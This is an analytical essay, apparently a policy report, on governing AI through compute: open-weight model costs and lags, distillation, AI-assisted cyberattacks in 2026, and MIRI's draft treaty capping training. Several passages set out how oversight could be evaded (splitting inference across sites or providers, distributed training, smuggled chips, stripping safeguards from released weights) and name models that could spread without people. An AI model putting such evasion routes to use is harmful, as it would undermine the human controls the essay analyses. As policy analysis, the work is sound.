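If the danger is fixed, the leading developers still provide warning. They are likely to reach the capability first, and the formula gives a rough estimate of how long small developers will take to follow. If control becomes impractical once a single server is enough, that is about six years at the threefold rate and three at the tenfold rate. Pilz and colleagues propose that governments use that time to require tests, share the results and protect whatever an attacker needs besides a model. For pathogens, that could mean screening orders for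 synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, which would remain choke points however cheap the model became.

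## Open weights, distillation and the cost of running a model

When a larger company such as DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba gives away a finished model, a small developer can use it without waiting for training to become cheap. Open-weight models are the part of AI most like the cheap rocket, because users need only the computers to run them.

### From one copy to ten thousand agents

Training takes tens of thousands of chips because the developer has to process trillions of tokens within a few months, but a single copy of the finished model only has to fit in memory. Barnett puts the leading open models at a terabyte, which is now a little low for the largest. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, the weights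 take up 1.4 terabytes and would download in about three hours over a fast office connection.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 chips. Three standard servers with eight chips each would leave some room for the model's working memory. At $2 per chip-hour, those 24 chips cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. A small company could afford to rent them for a year, and many individuals could afford to rent them for a weekend.

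But one copy can do only a limited amount of work. Suppose it can run 50 agents at once, where an agent is a model that works through a task on its own. An operator who wanted 10,000 agents would need 200 copies and 4,800 chips, which would cost about $230,000 a day. Many companies and most governments could pay this for a while, but few individuals could. The sounding rockets had a much worse problem of scale, because cooling the planet by a tenth of a degree would take two million launches.

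The number of copies of a model needed depends on the harm. One might be enough to help someone design a pathogen, whereas attacking thousands of companies at once would take many. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But computing power is scarce, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Anyone who wants thousands of chips has to compete with paying customers for them, which is much less of a problem for someone who needs 24 chips.

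### More computing for each task

A model can often do better on a task by using more computing power when it runs, to reason for longer before answering or to make many attempts and keep the best. Even a method that nearly always fails will probably work at least once if the user can repeat it often enough. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, with attempts in place of actors. The user also has to recognise a success, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes but hard for an untested biological design.

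Letting a model reason for longer or make repeated attempts doesn't add to its training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that might take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away, but only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. The second model would be at a tenth of the EU's threshold. Ansari found no duties triggered by inference compute in the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order or the UK's emerging code of practice.

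Large amounts of inference are expensive. Producing a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter. Training takes about six per token, because it also has to calculate how to adjust each parameter. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so producing 100 million tokens takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 1/450,000 of the compute used to train it. A million attempts at a task, each using 100 million tokens, would take more than twice as much compute as the training run and would occupy about 7,000 H100s for a month. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance that all of them failed.

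Barnett therefore suggests that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. The argument is more convincing about the total computing needed than about the need for large clusters. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, but separate attempts at a task can run independently, so an operator could divide them among many small sites. A regulator would have to add up the operator's computing across all of them.

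### How far open models trail the frontier

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treated the leading model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these samples.

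An open model can pass that rule and still probably be the weaker of the two. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI has found that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is roughly seven months of progress. The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because developers tune them for the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

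For security, a model's hacking ability matters more than its score on a general index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models, including GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it four months behind the best closed models on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the networks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

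AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so they were easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. In one, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 did as well as a stronger Claude model until step 11 and then stalled. Each GLM-5.2 attempt cost roughly $46, compared with $85 for the Claude models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse but cost only $1.19 per attempt.

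Models this large still need a server. Epoch AI also compared the frontier with models that fit on a single gaming card costing less than $2,500. In August 2025 the best of these smaller models trailed the frontier by six to seven months on three sets of tests and by 12.4 months in user ratings. The ratings may be the better guide, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Epoch AI assumed about half a byte per parameter and set aside some memory for the model's work, which limited it to models of about 40 billion parameters on Nvidia's RTX 5090. Long reasoning takes more memory than Epoch AI allowed for, so the largest of these models might not fit on the card when a task requires it.

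| Comparison | Period or date | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Hacking (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Models that fit on a gaming card (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

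The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this figure does not show that the gap has widened since July.

Compute thresholds would miss several of these open models even when they are trained. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro estimate is so close to the EU's threshold that the true figure could be on either side. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5, which was released six months earlier and which Epoch AI tentatively estimates took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eleven times as much as Kimi K2.5.

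### Distillation

Open models may catch up so quickly partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer collects a large number of questions, has the stronger model answer them, and trains its own model to predict those answers token by token. If the developer can see the probability, pᵢ, that the stronger model gives to each possible next token, its own model can learn to reproduce the whole set by minimising

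−(p₁ ln s₁ + p₂ ln s₂ + …)

where sᵢ is the probability that the weaker model gives to the same token. Companies that sell access to closed models usually reveal little more than the text. The text is still valuable, because a worked solution teaches a model more than a correct answer alone.

DeepSeek demonstrated the effect in January 2025, when it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on the outputs of its own 671-billion-parameter model, R1. The distilled model fits on a gaming graphics card and, in Epoch AI's data, scores 62% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 47% for Alibaba's version.

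On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

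The size of the lag does not show how much Chinese companies rely on distillation, since a few months is enough either to distil a model or to develop similar methods independently. Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train largely because of its design and its efficient use of chips, which a developer cannot learn just by collecting another model's answers. A better test would be how quickly Chinese companies match closed models they cannot use. ORF Middle East reports that only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the most cyber-capable American models. If Chinese companies matched those as quickly as they have matched models on general sale, distillation would look less important.

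Distillation also gives the stronger model's owner a point of control that downloading does not, because the model stays on the owner's computers. The owner can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts, though this is harder when a reseller buys access and passes it on to customers the owner cannot identify.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The best-documented misuse of cheap AI so far also involves resellers. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said the attackers' costs were low largely because they combined publicly available automated hacking tools with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The tools worked faster and more persistently than people, but exploited weaknesses that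 were not new. The NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The evidence for this rise is recent. Only three weeks earlier, the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two statements may refer to different things, since attackers can use AI more often without exploiting the newly discovered flaws.

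Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, at least seven times the spring rate. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but the count covers every kind of unauthorised access, so it does not show how much of the increase AI caused.

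These attackers have unilateral access, and there seem to be many of them. But each breach harms one organisation and the people who depend on it, so this access doesn't give them a way to cause harm on a planetary scale. The total harm from many breaches could be serious, but each one's effects would still be local. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

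Partial protection is worth having because the harms are local. If security measures stop 90% of similar attacks, they prevent roughly 90% of the damage. With Bostrom's pathogen, the 10% of attacks that get through could still be catastrophic.

Cyberattacks could become more like the pathogen, because many organisations depend on the same software and cloud companies. In 2017 the WannaCry program spread to about 150 countries within days, without help from AI. An attack that disabled shared infrastructure for weeks might affect people almost everywhere. The NCSC's warning in November was about the more ordinary risk of attackers finding old weaknesses sooner.

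### Decisions about release

AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and that others can remove its safeguards. If the weights had gone only to a limited group, the authorities might still stop further spread, but Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made more copies. Any test that might lead a developer to withhold a model therefore has to come before release, and should cover what the model can do without its safeguards.

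Few companies can produce an open model close to the frontier, so release is a choke point of a kind. But each company can decide alone, so the unilateralist's curse applies. If six companies each had an independent 10% chance of mistakenly releasing a model that was too dangerous, the chance that at least one would do so is about 47%. American law would not reach most of the companies able to release such models, because Chinese laboratories now lead in open releases. Even in the United States, the White House's new voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk leave out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

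Some commentators think it is already too late to restrict access. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as a sign that its members no longer believe they can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious actors. OODA Loop calls access controls a temporary solution at best, and notes that the US government imposed and later revoked export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Temporary restrictions can still be useful. AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models before attackers have similar ones without safeguards.

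Restrictions on open models would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July hack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, thinks this is overstated and wants companies not to release dangerous capabilities openly. He points out that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. ORF Middle East replies that most governments and companies may have no realistic alternative to open models for their defence, because they are not approved to use the strongest American models.

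### Checks on cloud customers

Companies that rent out computing could verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Ansari describes proposals to use such checks for AI training, where a few large customers rent chips for long periods. Inference is harder to check because it consists of huge numbers of small requests, many generated by other programs. Monitoring these requests would also reveal what people ask, which raises greater privacy concerns than monitoring a training run.

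Ansari assesses 20 ways to oversee inference, 15 of which rely on technology that large providers already use commercially. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The assessment covers only commercial providers, so it excludes models that people run on their own computers.

Large inference deployments are therefore still easier to detect than small ones. A provider would be very likely to notice a customer who rented 4,800 chips, although an operator might split the order among several providers. It would have little reason to question a customer who rented 24, since many ordinary companies do the same, and someone running a model on their own gaming card wouldn't need a provider. Customer checks are best suited to harms that require many copies of a model, and could also make it harder for resellers to buy access in bulk.

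### Stronger defences

Security measures work against anyone with a model, however they obtained it. On 1 December the NCSC called for urgent improvements after two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking test. It advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models remain six to seven months behind, they will reach a similar level around mid-2027.

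AI is helping developers fix software flaws. Horne said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. In October, however, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after its developers had fixed them but before users received the update, for about $1,000 per flaw.

The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) points out that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers do. An attacker loses little if an automated attempt fails, but an automated defence that makes a mistake could shut down the hospital systems it is meant to protect. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

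Outside computer security, a lag of several months may give defenders too little time. A software company can release a patch overnight, but developing, testing and producing a vaccine takes many months at best. The weights of a model that helped people make pathogens could therefore spread long before a defence was ready.

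## A proposed treaty to cap training compute

Once a dangerous model's weights are public, governments can only try to limit the damage. A treaty could instead stop anyone from training such a model. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its 15 articles are meant to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

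The United States and China would lead the agreement, and Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other country to follow. The halt could last for decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely. The draft is an example for negotiators to work from, and its numbers are guesses. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet.

### Limits on training

The draft treaty would ban AI training starting at one hundredth of the training-compute threshold in California's SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to disclose information.

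| Activity | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Keeps new models well below the frontier |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Prevents large upgrades to models already in circulation |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Shows inspectors what moderate compute can achieve |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, inspected facility | Makes illegal training slow |

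Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settle for compute because a developer can calculate it before a dangerous model exists. The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, and the treaty would let people keep using them. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the cap costs around a million dollars. It explains the low cap by comparing governments to a driver in fog who should brake because he knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is.

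MIRI also calls the cap a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. It imagined the treaty starting one or two years after publication. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the largest legal run after two years would achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2025. If it falls tenfold a year, the same run would achieve what took 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The treaty's technical body could lower the cap at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

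For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and could refuse if it used a technique that was not on an approved list. These runs would also serve as a warning system, because a surprisingly capable model trained with 10²³ FLOP would show the technical body that the caps were too high.

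### Clusters of 16 chips

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues assume that such a cluster would train at half its top speed, using a low-precision number format that doubles the chips' usual rate:

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that speed, an unregistered cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so its owner could train small models freely but would need a long time to reach the banned level of compute.

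Countries would have 120 days to find all their larger clusters and bring them under inspection. Existing large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running an existing model, which the treaty would allow, or training a new one. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could restrict a facility to running models. Any chips that inspectors could not check would have to stay off.

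The 16-chip limit also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of compressed weights would not fit in an unregistered cluster, but DeepSeek-V3, at about 340 gigabytes with the same compression, easily would. So the treaty would leave many small groups free to run capable models without supervision. Scher and colleagues accepted this because they thought models available in August 2025 were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They would need to reconsider if that changed before a treaty took effect.

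Small clusters are also hard to find. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 use 7 megawatts, and intelligence agencies could probably locate such a site. Sixteen use about 11 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and they expect that clusters of fewer than 100 would be difficult to find. Governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory declarations, and informants, who would receive asylum and protection from retaliation under the treaty. MIRI admits that a limit of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably.

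### Limits on research

A cap on compute would not stay effective for long if training methods kept improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. At a tenfold yearly gain, the limit would reach one chip in 14 months. Scher and colleagues think ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, doubt that anyone could monitor them, and consider it wrong to try.

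Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

The treaty would restrict research into making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. The restrictions would also cover training across scattered sites, the design of better AI chips, and new ways to manufacture them. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. The technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring.

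To enforce these limits, officials would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. It would therefore be hard to staff a frontier programme secretly. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers could easily escape attention.

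The treaty has a serious weakness because its compute caps depend on its research limits, which are harder to check. Inspectors can count chips, but an idea for a better training method may exist only in someone's notes. The treaty might still slow progress a great deal by ending publication, funding and lawful careers in the field, since most researchers want to obey the law.

### Fifteen ways to lose control

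Barnett, who had helped write the draft treaty, published *The Closing Window* in June 2026. It describes 15 developments, in four groups, that could make the treaty unworkable, and assesses how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Developments | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Untracked existing chips, untracked new chips, tampering with monitors | Two difficult, one reversible |
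| Training thresholds | Training across many sites, better algorithms, new approaches to AI, failed research limits | Two almost impossible, two difficult |
| Dangerous models | Training one, releasing one, releasing one that can run and spread without people | All three almost impossible |
| Politics | Dependence on AI, company influence, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement, geopolitical change | Two difficult, three reversible |

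Only five of the 15 are "almost impossible" to reverse, and all five concern methods or models. A government can change its mind about inspections, and hidden chips eventually wear out, but nobody can erase knowledge of a training method or recall every copy of a model. The ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements. They suggest that delay does the most harm where it lets methods and models advance, and less where the obstacle is political.

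Barnett thinks preventing training is much easier than controlling use, partly because training a large model takes many more chips than running it. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove this to a rival, because training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and developers save more copies as they go. A developer that wanted to keep a copy could also extract one more easily than an outside thief could. Once even one dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch what people ran, including on clusters too small to require registration.

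A model that could do AI research would cause problems for the treaty even if it could not harm anyone directly, because it could find better training methods through inference alone, which the treaty would otherwise permit. Interviews with human researchers would then reveal little about where progress was coming from.

Barnett also accepts the argument about cheap technology in the extreme case. If one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible. No one could register every gaming computer, and lowering the threshold would not help. The disagreement is therefore about whether governments can prevent or at least delay that situation. The treaty would try to do so by limiting research while training still needs large clusters.

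### The chip supply

For now, AI depends on chips that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips may come from only two or three of its plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, another essential part.

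The chip supply chain gives governments a much stronger choke point than they have with uranium enrichment, where Kemp thinks nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge unaided. Barnett notes that chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed and that new manufacturing methods have taken decades to mature. A small group with a brilliant training method would still need chips from this supply chain.

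Under the treaty, monitors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but countries outside the treaty could not. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory could keep supplying a country that had left the treaty. The two governments could also limit total chip production so that no country could build a stockpile and then race ahead. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, but it already admits international nuclear inspectors without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

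Controls at the factory do nothing about chips already sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with its chips, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang explained that Nvidia sells to computer manufacturers, which build the chips into larger systems and supply those to data centres and cloud companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). Senators also wanted to know how many chips had reached China, one of the subjects of McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

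Even the low estimate is a lot of computing power. At 40% of their usual rated speed, 100,000 H100s in one place could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. But they would draw at least 70 megawatts, and satellites could detect the heat and power lines of a site that size. Smuggled chips are therefore easiest to hide when their owners spread them across separate sites, but this makes them less useful for a large training run.

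Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the hardware for training across many small sites would cost about $2 million at 10²⁴ FLOP and about $4 billion at 10²⁶. A fairly small company could therefore afford to break the treaty's cap, while only a state or a very large company could afford a run at California's threshold. Better training methods would make the cheaper run more capable. Governments could respond by lowering the limit on unregistered clusters or by monitoring internet traffic, but both would intrude on many more people.

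Wider ownership would also weaken the choke point. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and governments may hide some chips at military sites. The absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. If 1% of ten million chips went missing, those 100,000 would be enough for the month-long run described above.

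Barnett recommends steering small buyers towards cloud services and requiring new chips to report their location in order to work. Neither measure needs a treaty, so governments could begin now. But secure monitoring built into chips could take two to five years to develop, and older chips would lack it. China is also building its own chip industry. American export controls make chips easier to track in the short term, but they give China another reason to develop a supply chain that the United States cannot control.

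### Whether inspectors could catch cheating

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors would be enough to monitor compliance with a treaty. Many sceptics think a treaty must wait for monitoring technology that can detect violations without exposing secrets. Under the paper's proposal, American and Chinese auditors would work inside each other's AI companies, question staff, and read internal messages, code and computing logs. The paper answers the objection that this would give away trade secrets by arguing that states can already steal most of them through hackers or insiders.

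That reply is only partly convincing. Stealing a secret takes time and may fail, so a company with a lead would still lose something by opening its records. Inspectors inside known companies would also miss a military project elsewhere. AI Frontiers relies on audits of chip suppliers to expose such projects, but those audits work better for future chips than for chips that smugglers have already moved.

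The draft treaty provides for inspections of suspected secret sites, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. However, every member of the executive council must consent to each inspection, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. As written, either could veto an inspection of its own territory, which makes the procedure weak for the two countries best able to cheat. Scher and colleagues expect both to keep spying on each other anyway, and a veto would arouse suspicion.

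Scher and colleagues point to the START nuclear treaties, under which American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made hundreds of visits to each other's weapons sites. These visits show that hostile governments can accept intrusive inspections. But the inspectors counted missiles and warheads, which is simpler than finding out whether a company has invented a better algorithm.

### Freedom and concentrated power

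The treaty would require governments to track chips, monitor researchers and punish some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defend the treaty's restrictions only because compute caps would fail without them. They cite American law on nuclear secrets, which automatically restricts certain information even when a private person discovers it. They note that the constitutionality of that rule is unsettled.

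Critics also worry that officials could use the treaty's powers for repression. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is more dangerous, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. This answer is less persuasive to anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off, since they would be accepting surveillance now to avoid a concentration of power that may never happen.

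*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports having the ability to restrain AI but raises some of the same concerns. International restraint could centralise AI development and give authoritarian governments an advantage. A badly run effort could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. It could also let unused progress build up, which society would have to absorb suddenly when the restrictions ended.

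### American and Chinese incentives

Under the treaty, the United States would give up its lead in AI, and China would have to admit American inspectors. Neither could gain much by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States paused, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years after both countries paused. They therefore want a global agreement from the start, though they describe stages that begin with hotlines and exchanges of information.

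They argue mainly that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country, whoever built it. Abecassis compares the treaty to a military alliance and gives historical examples of enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison depends on both governments seeing the threat, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to stop. A leader who puts the risk of extinction at 10% has a strong reason to sign, but one who considers it negligible would mostly see the economic and military disadvantages.

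More modest cooperation might appeal to both sides sooner. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China already requires companies to register and test models, and that future advances in safety testing could come from either country. The Center for American Progress urged the two governments to use their September 2026 meeting to gain time for AI controls to catch up. Shared tests and incident reports would give officials some practice in checking each other's claims, though they would not cap training.

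The full treaty would start with sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to cooperate. As a last resort, it would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never signed. A member could leave with 12 months' notice but would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues say that spelling out the threat of sanctions and force makes it more effective and harder to misuse. A strike could destroy a known data centre before a training run finished, but after that, copies of the weights might already be somewhere else.
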